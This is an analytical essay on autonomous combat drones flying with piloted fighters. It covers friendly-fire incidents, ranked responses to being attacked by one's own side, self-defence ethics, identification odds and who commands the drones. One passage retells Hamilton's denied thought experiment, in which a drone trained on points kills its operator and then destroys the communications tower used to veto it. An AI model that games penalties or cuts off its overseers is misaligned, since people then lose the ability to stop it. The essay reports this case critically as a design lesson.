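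Autonomy can reduce the danger too. According to the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew would probably have recognised their error if they had waited, but they believed a missile was coming at them. Because a CCA has nobody aboard, it can take the risk of waiting longer, repeating the IFF signal, or flying closer to use a camera. Software can also test the aircraft's IFF equipment continuously and avoid treating a missing reply as suspicious while that equipment is faulty. Engineers would have to build and test such a rule, but it would have addressed one of the main failures aboard the Gettysburg.

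### When its own side takes it for an enemy drone

An autonomous aircraft may be more likely to be misidentified than the fighters it accompanies. Both American CCA types are much smaller than an F-15E, and crews who have spent days under drone attack will be looking for small aircraft without pilots. An older signature library may not include a new CCA. When the CCA returns to base, it will fly towards the defenders, as the Tornado and the Super Hornets did.

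Once a side flies its own drones, its crews also can no longer assume that a drone is an enemy. If 20 enemy jet drones approach a base whose defenders have none, any jet drone a crew sees is an enemy. If 30 friendly CCAs are flying home at the same time, a jet drone has a 60% chance of being friendly. Crews who learned to shoot at drones before their own side had any will need new training and a way to tell friendly drones from enemy ones.

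A CCA with a damaged data link may stop sending position reports just as it loses contact with its operator, then turn for home on a path that nobody nearby expects. It has no crew aboard to call the battery on the radio. Designers can reduce the risk of misidentification by giving the IFF transponder its own power supply and antenna, so that it keeps working when the data link fails. Planners can send the CCA's lost-link route to every battery and fighter before take-off. The RAF's recommendation of a positive IFF check after take-off would also be easy to apply, since a CCA that fails the check can turn back before it reaches the fighting.

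Air-defence crews may also shoot more readily when they believe that nobody is aboard. This is reasonable if they are right, because the loss of a CCA is only financial, while a real attack on a base could kill people. But the Gettysburg's crew believed they were firing at cruise missiles, when each target was a jet with two people aboard. Letting crews fire at suspected drones on weaker evidence therefore also endangers any piloted aircraft they might mistake for a drone.

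## What an autonomous aircraft should do when its own side attacks it

On 24 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt none of the battery's crew. A different Patriot battery had shot down the British Tornado the day before and killed both men aboard, so the F-16 pilot may have saved his own life by attacking his own side, whereas an autonomous aircraft would have had no pilot to save.

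### What the pilot and the battery knew

Reports give different dates for the incident. Fox News covered US Central Command's announcement on Tuesday 25 March, in which a spokesman said the incident happened on Monday. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an AFP report, also gives Monday, and the Los Angeles Times gives 24 March. Fox News' later article, *Centcom*, gives 25 March, probably because its writer used the date of the announcement.

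The aircraft was an F-16CJ, a version equipped to attack air-defence radars. It was flying to a mission near Baghdad (Dewitte, 2003, *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*). The pilot knew a radar had locked on to him but may not have known whose it was. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot might have taken it for an Iraqi missile system and "did the right thing". The Defense Science Board described the battery as one "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

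Other pilots could apparently tell when a Patriot was tracking them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes crews who dropped chaff, turned hard and called radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. The Air Force insisted that the pilot who fired did not know he was shooting at Americans. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic and said the Army now had "one radar they can't target us with any more". His remark shows how badly trust had broken down, but is not evidence of what the pilot who fired knew.

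The people at the battery probably knew even less. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. They were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003). If these accounts are right, nobody was at the controls when the radar locked on.

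It is unclear whether the battery would have fired. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery "apparently" locked on and prepared to fire. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in that war but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The F-16 pilot gave the battery a real threat to shoot at by firing one of these missiles.

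A radar warning can also be false. In November 1996 an F-16 pilot patrolling southern Iraq fired an anti-radiation missile because his instruments indicated that an Iraqi radar was tracking him. *Radar Didn’t Target Pilot Who Fired Missile in Iraq*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Pentagon's later analysis found no support for the warning. The pilot had still followed his orders. In *Warning Gear Triggers Missile Strikes*, Kozaryn (1996) quotes Defense Secretary William Perry as saying that a warning from the aircraft's own equipment was enough to authorise a shot. This rule may be defensible when a pilot could die within seconds, but it is too permissive for an aircraft with nobody aboard.

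### Seven responses, from least to most harmful

If a CCA carrying the same missile had been in the F-16's place, with an operator required to approve any shot, it should have tried every defense that would not endanger the battery's crew. If those failed, the operator should have let the battery destroy the CCA rather than approve a shot.

| Response | Main danger to friendly forces | Acceptable against a known friendly crew? |
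|---|---|---|
| Identify itself | The signal may reveal the CCA to the enemy | Yes |
| Call for a ceasefire | Almost none | Yes |
| Leave | The CCA may leave a gap in someone's protection | Yes |
| Release decoys | The missile may turn towards another friendly aircraft | Yes, if no other aircraft is close |
| Jam the radar | The battery may miss a real attack | Briefly, if a missile is in the air |
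| Disable the radar | The explosion may kill someone, and the battery stops protecting others | Not to save the CCA alone |
| Destroy the attacker | The crew die | No |

The table ranks the responses by harm, but the CCA does not have to try them one at a time. If a missile is already on its way, the CCA can answer IFF signals, call for help, turn away and drop chaff all at once.

Identification may fail for reasons the CCA cannot fix. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, tests showed that transponders became overloaded when too many radars queried them. In 2003, commanders told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art. A CCA under attack by its own side should answer in every mode it has and send its position over the data link, unless a nearby enemy could use those signals to find it.

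A ceasefire call has to reach someone who can stop the attack. If the battery's crew were sheltering from mortars, they might not have heard a radio message to their control station. The Army briefing recommended running the batteries manually and giving air-defence controllers better ways to talk directly to aircraft. A CCA has no pilot to call for a ceasefire, so it needs a standard distress message that goes to the battery, its headquarters and any radar aircraft at the same time. The CCA's operator should follow up by voice.

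Bluffing falls somewhere between using a decoy and jamming. During the 1991 Gulf War, when an Iraqi radar locked on to them, pilots commonly called "Magnum" on the radio, the code word for an anti-radiation missile launch. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Above & Beyond*, the Iraqis often listened in and quickly shut the radar down, and even unarmed reconnaissance aircraft reportedly did this. A false launch call might also make a friendly battery shut down its radar, but it could convince the crew that they were under attack.

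Jamming a Patriot radar can endanger people indirectly, because that radar may be the only one searching for a ballistic missile aimed at a camp full of soldiers. A CCA should therefore jam only the signals that guide the missile chasing it, and stop as soon as the danger has passed. It should not jam merely because a friendly radar has locked on to it.

A shot meant only to "disable" a friendly battery can still kill people. An unnamed defence official told AFP that the F-16's missile hurt nobody partly because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. The same shot could have killed an American if a technician had been working beside the radar. A reliable way to switch off a friendly launcher without explosives, if one existed, would rank much higher in the table.

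### Why the CCA should accept its own loss

The case for never firing at a crew known to be friendly rests on three claims: the crew are mistaken and have done nothing to deserve death, a person's life matters more than a machine, and the CCA has no life of its own to weigh against theirs.

Real incidents support the first claim. Central Command found no negligence by the crew who shot down the Tornado. After the F-16 incident, its spokesman told Fox News that "all parties involved executed according to their training." Investigators also found that the pilots of an A-10 attack aircraft that fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah the day before had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). Some friendly-fire crews are careless, but a CCA cannot tell whether a crew was careless while a missile is in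 the air.

However, the attacker's innocence does not by itself rule out killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Defense* (Parry and Frowe, 2021) discusses Robert Nozick's example of a person blown down a well by the wind. She will crush someone trapped at the bottom unless the trapped person vaporises her with a ray gun. She is not acting at all, so she is not culpable. On the view that only culpable attackers lose their protection against being killed, the trapped person may not shoot. Parry and Frowe report that many people find this implausibly restrictive.

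The restrictive view has serious defenders, although *Self-Defense and Culpability* calls it a minority opinion. The paper lists Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka among the philosophers who apply it to at least some innocent threats. *Self-Defense, Innocent Aggressors, and the Duty of Martyrdom* (2010) argues for the traditional doctrine, which permits defensive force against innocent aggressors as well as guilty ones. Its title refers to the main objection to the restrictive view, that it seems to require innocent victims to let themselves be killed.

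A Patriot crew is also more responsible for the danger than someone the wind has blown down a well, because the crew chose to fire. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) calls a person who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat, but not enough to be culpable, a "minimally responsible threatener". One of its examples is someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes that a risky activity will cause no wrongful harm. A pilot about to be killed by such a crew would therefore have a stronger case for shooting back than the victim in the well.

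The argument for a ban does not depend on settling that dispute, because nobody is aboard the CCA. Lang, in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, argues that permission to defend comes mainly from the defender, who has done nothing to lose their own protection from harm. This explains why the victim in the well may shoot even though the falling person is innocent. A drone has no such permission, because destroying it does not wrong it. Ford, in *Rights-Based Justifications for Self-Defense*, also notes that rights-based accounts presume the right to self-defense belongs to human beings. The CCA therefore may not defend itself under the permissive view, because it has nobody to defend, or under the restrictive view, because the attacking crew are not culpable. Klein's legal argument that an empty aircraft has no "self" supports much the same conclusion.

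The air force loses property if its CCA is destroyed, and protecting property can justify some force, but hardly killing innocent people. If someone could avoid a broken finger only by breaking both of an innocent person's arms, many would say they should accept the broken finger. The loss of a machine is harder to compare with the loss of a life, because the money lost could have bought something that saved lives elsewhere. But that benefit is remote and uncertain, while the crew's deaths would be immediate and certain.

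Self-defence also requires that force be necessary. *Should You Stand Your Ground*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a skilled parachutist who can escape a murderer by jumping or by shooting him, and suggests that most people would think it wrong to shoot. The operator of a lone CCA has a similar alternative to shooting, since letting the drone be shot down kills no one as long as the wreckage falls clear of people.

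A ban on shooting back also helps air defense crews and friendly drones work together. If a battery's crew believed that friendly drones might shoot back, they would have a reason to fire first at any drone they were unsure about. Some aircraft will be lost because of the ban, and a battery that keeps making the same mistake could destroy several. The remedy is for a commander to order the battery to stop.

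### When the attacker's identity is uncertain

The ban applies to a crew known to be friendly, but in a real attack the operator may have only an estimate. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker is hostile, *G* the gain from stopping an enemy, and *L* the loss from killing a friend. (*L* had other meanings in the earlier examples.) As in the calculation for Arkin's argument, firing does more good than harm only when

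*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, that is, when *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If killing a friend would be 100 times as bad as stopping an enemy would be good, the attacker must be at least 100 times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. The threshold is therefore a probability of 100/101, or about 99%, that the attacker is an enemy.

Suppose that four out of five radars that lock on to CCAs in an area are hostile, so the odds that a given radar is hostile start at 4 to 1. The operator checks a list of friendly batteries and finds none at the radar's position. If the list omits 4% of friendly batteries and never includes an enemy one, a missing entry is 25 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. The odds rise to 100 to 1, which just reaches the threshold. If the list omits more than 4% of friendly batteries, a missing entry is not enough to justify the shot.

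That standard is hard for a list to meet when units keep moving. In 2003 the Patriot units followed the armoured columns into Iraq, so a list could have been wrong within hours of being drawn up.

The starting odds of 4 to 1 may also be too high. By mid-April 2003, Central Command believed that Patriots had shot down two coalition jets and an Iraqi surface-to-air missile had shot down one, an A-10. A coalition pilot therefore could not safely assume that a missile radar was Iraqi, although the count does not show that most attackers were friendly, because it leaves out the Iraqi missiles that missed.

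### What the threshold leaves out

The formula compares firing with doing nothing, but the CCA usually has other options, such as turning away. If turning away gives it a 70% chance of survival, and saving the CCA is the only benefit of shooting, then shooting can raise that chance by at most 30 percentage points. *G* falls to 0.3 of its earlier value, and the threshold rises to about 99.7%.

It also treats the probability as fixed. If ten more seconds would let the operator reach the battery's headquarters, waiting may be worth more than a small increase in the CCA's chance of survival. The probability may also be wrong, most likely when jamming or a broken data link has removed the evidence that would have identified a friend.

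A threshold that seems strict for one aircraft allows more mistakes across a fleet. If CCAs fired 200 times when the probability that the target was an enemy was exactly 99%, they would hit two friendly aircraft on average. A commander who finds that unacceptable can raise *L*, but someone has to choose its value because the mathematics doesn't supply one. The resulting threshold can look more objective than that choice.

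The formula also assigns a finite value to a friendly crew, so a large enough *G* would justify a shot at people who were probably friends. For a lone CCA, the threshold therefore works best as an extra condition. If the attacker is known to be friendly, the CCA does not shoot. If the attacker's identity is uncertain, the CCA may shoot only if the operator clears a very high threshold, has no safer response left, and has permission under the rules of engagement.

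### When an enemy imitates a friend

An enemy who knew about the ban would have a reason to pose as a friend. If any friendly signal stopped a CCA from shooting, an enemy fighter with a captured transponder could destroy one CCA after another without any of them firing back.

The value of a signal depends on how often an enemy can fake it. Suppose 80% of the aircraft that attack CCAs are hostile, and that friends give the correct encrypted IFF reply 95% of the time and enemies 1% of the time. An attacker that gives the correct reply then has only a 4% chance of being hostile. If the enemy steals the key and can reply correctly as often as friends do, that chance is 80%, the same as before the reply.

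Even then, the probability is well below 99%. A compromised code should make the operator uncertain again, but a friendly reply should not count as a sign of hostility, because friends will keep sending it until they receive a new key. The operator needs evidence that is harder for the enemy to copy, such as voice contact with the pilot or a radar track that goes back to the aircraft's take-off.

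The air force may still lose several CCAs before it discovers the deception and changes its keys, though commanders can limit the losses by pulling the aircraft back while they check. Losing them may be expensive, but otherwise an enemy with one stolen key could trick the air force into shooting at its own pilots.

### When the same friend is about to kill the piloted lead

The argument changes when the mistaken attacker also threatens the fighter that the CCA accompanies, because there is now a person to defend. The fighter's pilot is as innocent as the crew on the ground and, on the permissive view, may shoot back as a last resort. The CCA's operator, who is safe, has less reason to prefer one innocent person to another and must also consider how many people each choice would endanger.

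Suppose the lead has a 60% chance of being lost if the CCA does nothing, and a 20% chance if the CCA fires on the battery's radar and disables it. If the lead is a single-seat fighter, the shot saves 0.4 lives on average. If three soldiers near the radar each have a 10% chance of dying, the shot kills 0.3 people on average, but at 15% each it kills 0.45, which is more than it saves. Nobody could estimate those risks accurately enough in the time available to tell these two cases apart.

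Timing makes a justified shot even rarer. Before the battery launches, an attack on its radar could save the lead, but the operator cannot be sure the battery will fire. Once the battery has launched, the attack may come too late. Older Patriot missiles depend on the ground radar until they reach the target, so destroying the radar could make one miss. But a Patriot missile flies faster than a HARM, so a HARM fired in reply from about the same distance would probably hit the radar after the Patriot had reached the lead. If the attacker is a fighter whose AIM-120 is already homing by itself, killing the pilot would not stop the missile.

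The CCA can help the lead without shooting by warning the pilot, sending the ceasefire message, releasing decoys, and jamming the battery's radar for longer than would be acceptable to save itself. It can also draw the missile towards itself, since one of the main reasons to have a CCA there is that it can be sacrificed to save the lead. If all this fails, a human might be justified in ordering a shot at the radar that would probably spare the crew. Deliberately killing the crew would need much better evidence than anyone is likely to have in a few seconds. Commanders should not pre-authorise either shot, because the CCA cannot predict whether a call to the battery is about to succeed.

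### When the friendly attacker is also uncrewed

If a CCA mistakenly attacks another CCA from the same air force, nobody is aboard either aircraft, so the moral argument for a ban mostly disappears. Shooting down the attacker may still make little sense, because if the two aircraft are equally valuable, it just exchanges one loss for another. But if the faulty aircraft would go on to destroy two more, or attack a piloted fighter, shooting it down could prevent a much greater loss.

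A CCA might attack its own side because of a software error or because an enemy has taken control of it. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, lists capture and hacking among the risks of military robots. The operators should first order the attacking aircraft to stop and switch off its weapons. If it does not respond, they can jam it or send other aircraft away before anyone considers shooting it down.

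The aircraft that appears to be attacking may not be the faulty one. If a software error makes a CCA mistake a rejoining wingman for an attacker, another CCA running the same software may mistake the first for an attacker too. If CCAs are allowed to shoot at faulty friendly aircraft, one error could then lead two healthy aircraft to fight each other. The operator should therefore confirm the attack using a source other than the software of the aircraft that seems to be under attack.

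The operator also has to be sure that nobody is aboard. The Gettysburg's crew got this wrong with both Super Hornets. Suppose the contact is either an enemy drone or a friendly one, and both are worth the same, so that *L* equals *G*. The threshold for firing is then 50%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the aircraft, if friendly, has a crew, and that losing it and its crew would be as bad as losing 100 drones. The average loss from shooting a friend rises to 5.95 drones, and the threshold rises to about 86%.

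### Hamilton's story of a drone that attacked its operator

A well-known story describes the opposite danger, a drone that turns on its own side. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about what he called a simulated test. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After trainers made it lose points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

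Hamilton and an Air Force spokesperson both denied that any such simulation had taken place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not verify every simulation the service might have run, but found no evidence that the events happened as first described.

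The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. As a thought experiment, it illustrates a weakness in protecting people only by deducting points. A penalty, like *L* in the formula, only lowers the score, and a system trained to maximise its score may accept the penalty or find a way to avoid it. The War Zone asked why the drone's designers would have made it lose points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

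Engineers can build that block into a CCA outside the learned software, as a weapon lock that opens only on an authenticated order from the operator. A drone that destroyed the communications tower would then lose its only means of getting permission to fire. In Hamilton's story, attacking the tower helps the drone only if it is allowed to fire whenever it receives no refusal.

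## Who gives the orders when piloted and autonomous aircraft fly together

Before a weapon lock can depend on an authenticated order, the air force has to decide who may give one. In a mixed formation, several people may be able to send instructions to a CCA: the formation's lead pilot, an officer in a radar aircraft, an operator on the ground, and staff at a headquarters hundreds of kilometres away. They see different parts of the battle and may want the same aircraft to do different things.

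### Command, control, weapon release and flight safety

Command is the authority to decide what an aircraft should do and to give the order. Control is the means of directing the aircraft and receiving its reports, which for a CCA are a data link and a display. Weapon-release authority is the power to order or refuse a shot. Responsibility for flight safety is the duty to keep the aircraft clear of the ground, other aircraft and airspace it has no permission to enter.

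A fighter pilot flying alone usually holds most of these at once, so people seldom need to tell them apart. With a CCA, they can easily be split among different people and systems. The Australian Ghost Bat, for example, got its authorisation to shoot from a radar aircraft, not from the fighter flying with it. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) reports that in early flights of the YFQ-42A, software determined how the aircraft carried out its task while a test pilot stood by to override it. The pilot was responsible for safety but did not choose each turn.

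On a combat patrol, a headquarters might assign two CCAs to a formation, the flight lead might give them their tasks, an officer in a radar aircraft might approve their shots, and a ground operator might watch their engines and fuel. Nobody would be in charge of everything, but this can work if each person knows the limits of their authority.

Writers often use the word "control" without making these differences clear. Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, uses it in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* to mean a human's command authority over an autonomous teammate, like a flight lead's authority over the other fighters in a formation. Her definition excludes moving the aircraft's flight surfaces or setting its engine. A report that an F-22 "controlled" a drone may therefore mean that the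 pilot chose the drone's tasks, that the orders went through the F-22's radio, or both.

### Four candidates for command

The US Air Force is starting by having the flight lead give the orders. F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to direct CCAs from the air, followed by F-35 and F-47 pilots, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). A flight lead is close to the CCAs, faces the same threats and can change the plan without asking anyone, but also has to fly and fight. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said in December 2026 that operators already faced an overwhelming mental load, and that connecting every sensor could drown them in data.

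An air battle manager directs several formations from the ground or from a radar aircraft. Air University's *Air battle managers, DAF Battle Network a lethal combo* compares the job to that of an offensive coordinator, the coach who plans a football team's attack. The battle manager sees more of the battle than a flight lead but has more aircraft to think about. *Skunk Works shows airborne battle management of AI pilots* (Haywood, 2024) describes a Lockheed Martin trial in which a battle manager in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s flown by AI, which then worked together against simulated enemies. Because the battle manager had only two aircraft to direct, the trial was a better test of the touchscreen than of the workload of directing several formations.

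A ground operator has no aircraft to fly and can hand over to a colleague when tired. The Air Force has tested prototypes of a portable ground station for commanding CCAs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer*. The weakness of ground control is the link to the aircraft, which adds delay and which an enemy can jam. *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, an older paper by Edwards, a Royal Air Force officer, puts the usual delay for remotely operated aircraft at one to five seconds. This delay matters much more for an order to stop an attack than for a routine order, such as one to patrol farther north.

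Ground operators will probably have some part in most missions, whoever commands the fighting. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, reports from an Air Force panel that CCAs may take off from different bases and meet the piloted fighters in the air. Someone has to launch them, hand control to the flight lead, and later take it back.

The air operations centre, the headquarters that plans the whole air campaign, issues a daily air tasking order that assigns aircraft to missions. Its staff are the best people to move CCAs between formations because they can compare the needs of formations that know nothing of one another. However, they are poorly placed to approve a shot at a contact that a pilot 800 kilometres away has been watching for a minute.

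Air forces can combine these arrangements. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney, 2022) distinguishes tethered CCAs, which serve one flight lead, from untethered ones, which support the whole mission. *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025), published in the journal of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, describes a similar range, from a wingman that works closely with one fighter to an aircraft that receives only occasional updates from a person. Anderson, a US Air Force colonel, thinks that to make its aircraft work together, the alliance most urgently needs to agree on common communications for ground stations, fighters and drones. Without them, an allied battle manager could be authorized to direct a CCA but unable to send it instructions.

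### Matching the commander to the mission

CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, by Benjamin Jensen and three military officers, argues that the right commander depends on the mission. A pilot in the cockpit can respond faster to changes, while a single staff in a command centre can send aircraft from many places against the same objective. The essay traces this tension through American air operations since the Second World War. In Korea, for example, the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps had divided command structures and struggled to coordinate their aircraft.

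The Air Force already tries to get both benefits through what it calls centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Senior commanders set the objectives, and the people closer to the fighting decide how to reach them. CSIS applies the idea to three kinds of campaign, with exceptions in two.

| Mission | Who should direct the CCAs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterair: seeking out enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Flight lead | The enemy's reactions quickly upset the plan |
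| Counterair: defending against aircraft and missiles | Command centre or radar aircraft | Fighters, ships and ground batteries have to work together |
| Interdiction: attacking supplies and routes behind the front | Command centre | The choice of target depends on the wider campaign |
| Interdiction: searching an area for mobile targets | Flight lead | Nobody knows in advance exactly where the targets are |
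| Close air support for ground troops | A controller with the troops | The ground battle changes quickly |

CSIS imagines a fighter sweep, a mission to find and destroy enemy fighters, flown by two F-35s with four CCAs each. When the flight lead learns that there are more enemy aircraft than expected, she orders the CCAs to jam and harass them while the F-35s pull back and consult a radar aircraft or the command centre. This saves time only if the CCAs have ready-made tasks that she can assign with a few commands.

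In the interdiction example, a warship and a ground battery fire Tomahawk missiles at the same target, and the command centre sends CCAs to protect the missiles from enemy fighters. A flight lead could direct the escort, but the centre knows when both salvos will launch and can send CCAs without tying up any pilots.

CSIS reaches these recommendations by reasoning about a fictional war. It doesn't measure how long a command centre takes to respond or how many CCAs a pilot can direct, and it calls for war games and exercises to test the ideas. The Tornado shootdown supports its advice on defence, because a battery better connected to the wider air picture might have recognised the aircraft as friendly. But a distant commander's picture can also be wrong, and under central control the mistake would affect more aircraft.

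### Taking CCAs away from a formation

The type of mission cannot always determine who gives the orders, as CSIS's hardest case shows. F-35s and CCAs are flying a fighter sweep when the command centre learns that enemy fighters are moving to attack a valuable aircraft, such as a tanker or radar aircraft, hundreds of miles away. The centre redirects the CCAs to protect it, and the F-35s continue the sweep at greater risk than planned.

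The flight lead is supposed to control sweeps, but here the centre overrules the lead. This makes sense because the lead doesn't know enough to compare the two dangers. Suppose there are four single-seat F-35s, and losing the CCAs raises each pilot's risk of death from 5% to 10%. That adds an average of 0.2 deaths. If the distant aircraft has 20 people aboard and the CCAs cut its risk of being lost from 50% to 20%, they prevent an average of six deaths.

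Even a one-percentage-point reduction in the distant aircraft's risk would save as many lives as the diversion would lose. But if the F-35s have already begun an attack that depends on the CCAs' missiles, diverting the CCAs might raise each pilot's risk from 5% to 40%. The expected loss would then be 1.4 lives, and the diversion would have to reduce the distant aircraft's risk by seven percentage points to save as many. The lead knows much better than the centre which of these situations the formation is in.

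A CCA may be too far away to help, which would settle the question without comparing the risks. At 250 metres per second, it needs 32 minutes to fly 300 miles. If the enemy fighters will attack in 20 minutes, diverting it might weaken the sweep without saving anyone.

The centre should therefore decide where the CCAs are most needed but, if there is time, ask the flight lead how their departure would affect the sweep. It also has to name their next commander. CSIS describes sending the CCAs to a new fight but doesn't specify who directs them during the half hour before they arrive, or who may approve their shots once they do. If the order doesn't specify this, the F-35 lead may believe that the battle manager is directing them while the battle manager waits for the lead to hand them over.

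### "Live, live, die"

In 2022, before the Air Force had chosen either of its current CCAs, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, said that a person would consent before any lethal weapon left the aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. He imagined an airman giving a CCA an order like "live, live, die", which would mean sparing the first two potential targets and attacking the third.

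Major General Scott Jobe of the Air Force's Air Combat Command expected that, at least at first, a person flying nearby would mark the target on a screen or press a button. Until that person did so, the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) would follow its mission plan and simpler commands about how to behave. He told F-22 and F-35 pilots to think of it as "an extension of your weapons bay". He also described a human "in or on the loop", but the Air Force's later promise on weapon release rules out the looser "on the loop" arrangement.

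An attack order such as "Die" is quick to give but leaves out details the software needs. Suppose a pilot marks the eastern of two tracks for attack and the two aircraft then cross. If the software confuses the tracks, it may apply the order to the aircraft the pilot meant to spare. The order should therefore expire after a short time, or immediately if the track breaks or merges with another. The pilot also needs a cancel command that works until the missile leaves the aircraft.

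Flight tests have shown that an F-22 pilot can give orders to a drone. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over the Nevada Test and Training Range directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a CCA. According to GA-ASI (2025), the company's aeronautical division, the pilot used a tablet, each aircraft carried a software-defined radio, and the flight was one of a series paid for with internal research funds.

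The second flight, announced in February 2026, took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California with the Air Force's involvement. The F-22 pilot ordered the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a combat patrol and engage an airborne threat, according to GA-ASI (2026). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) makes clear that the engagement was simulated, although GA-ASI's description of the flight as a "live engagement" between the two aircraft could suggest a real attack.

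Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 pilot directed an actual CCA, the YFQ-44A, in October 2026, and that its tasks included simulated combat. Airforce Technology adds that the pilot directed only one aircraft and that the arrangement is meant to leave larger tactical decisions to the fighter pilot. These flights are good evidence that the orders get through and that software can act on them, but they provide little evidence about whether a pilot under attack could check three contacts on a screen and correctly decide which one to shoot down.

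### A wrong turn during a test flight

Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. He now works at Air Combat Command's headquarters, but the views in his essay are his own. He compares the job to handling a dog. With one keystroke, he went from being a pilot to supervising software that might do something he didn't expect.

The first time a CCA flew with the shared autonomy software, its task was to hold a height and speed inside an area on the map. It had to choose which way to turn to stay inside, which would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but it made an inappropriate turn. To reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, and perhaps a collision, Search ordered it onto a heading planned before the flight.

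This surprise was a mistake, but Search thinks many surprises will be improvements. In his example, a CCA is on patrol when one corner of its area becomes unavailable. The operator expects it to follow the new boundary, but it cuts across instead, which lets it cover more ground. An operator who sees only the unexpected turn cannot easily tell whether the software has found a better route or failed.

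Older procedures treat behaviour nobody programmed as a fault. Search argues that if operators treat every surprise from a CCA that way, the Air Force will pay for software that can improvise and then prevent it from doing so. He has reviewed the three volumes of flying manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for CCAs, and he says no existing guidance teaches operators to judge "whether a surprising agent is smart or broken".

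He proposes an "agent manual" that would cover every aircraft using the same control software. The Air Force already has manuals for flight testing and medical evacuation that apply across many types of aircraft. The new manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for people. For example, software that has learned to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in an irregular area.

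The manual would give these ratings as probabilities. Simulators could map how reliably the software performs each task, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in training. Search rejects three other solutions. He thinks that senior leaders should not dictate how combat crews use the aircraft, that a manual with only a general warning to expect surprises would be too vague, and that Directive 3000.09 is the wrong place for such detail.

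Reliability figures would help, but an operator also needs to know how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose nine in ten of the software's unexpected actions are improvements, and overriding an improvement loses one unit of usefulness. Near piloted aircraft, where letting a fault continue might lose 100 units, trusting the software loses 10 units on average and overriding it loses 0.9. The operator should override, even though the software is usually right. If the CCA is alone over the sea and a fault would lose only five units, trusting the software loses 0.5 units on average, so the operator should let the action continue.

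The figures would also go out of date. Search himself points out that a bug in the latest update can spoil even a very well-trained agent. If the software is updated overnight, the previous day's reliability map might describe a program the aircraft no longer runs.

### Why other crews need predictable aircraft

When a CCA does something unexpected, its operator may have time to judge whether the action makes sense, but the pilot of a tanker 10 kilometres away does not have the operator's display and may not know the CCA's task. Members of the panel Cantwell describes said everyone sharing the airspace must be able to trust CCAs to stay in their assigned blocks, keep their distance and behave predictably.

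The friendly-fire cases strengthen this argument. A CCA that takes a short cut to save a few minutes may leave the planned route and height that mark it as friendly, and an air-defence battery may then mistake it for an enemy drone.

Software can also find solutions that its commanders would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Penney describes an industry simulation in which a swarm of autonomous aircraft bunched together on the way to a target, sacrificing those on the outside so that those on the inside could get through. A commander might accept losing cheap drones this way, but not if the software placed a piloted fighter on the outside.

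Complete predictability also has a drawback, because an enemy can learn how CCAs behave and plan around it. The best compromise is to make CCAs strictly predictable where other people depend on them and give them more freedom elsewhere. Their altitude blocks, distance from friendly aircraft, weapon permissions and routes home should be fixed limits. Within those limits, they can search, turn and spread out in ways the operator did not expect. Search's patrol aircraft could cut its corner under this rule if the short cut stayed inside its assigned airspace.

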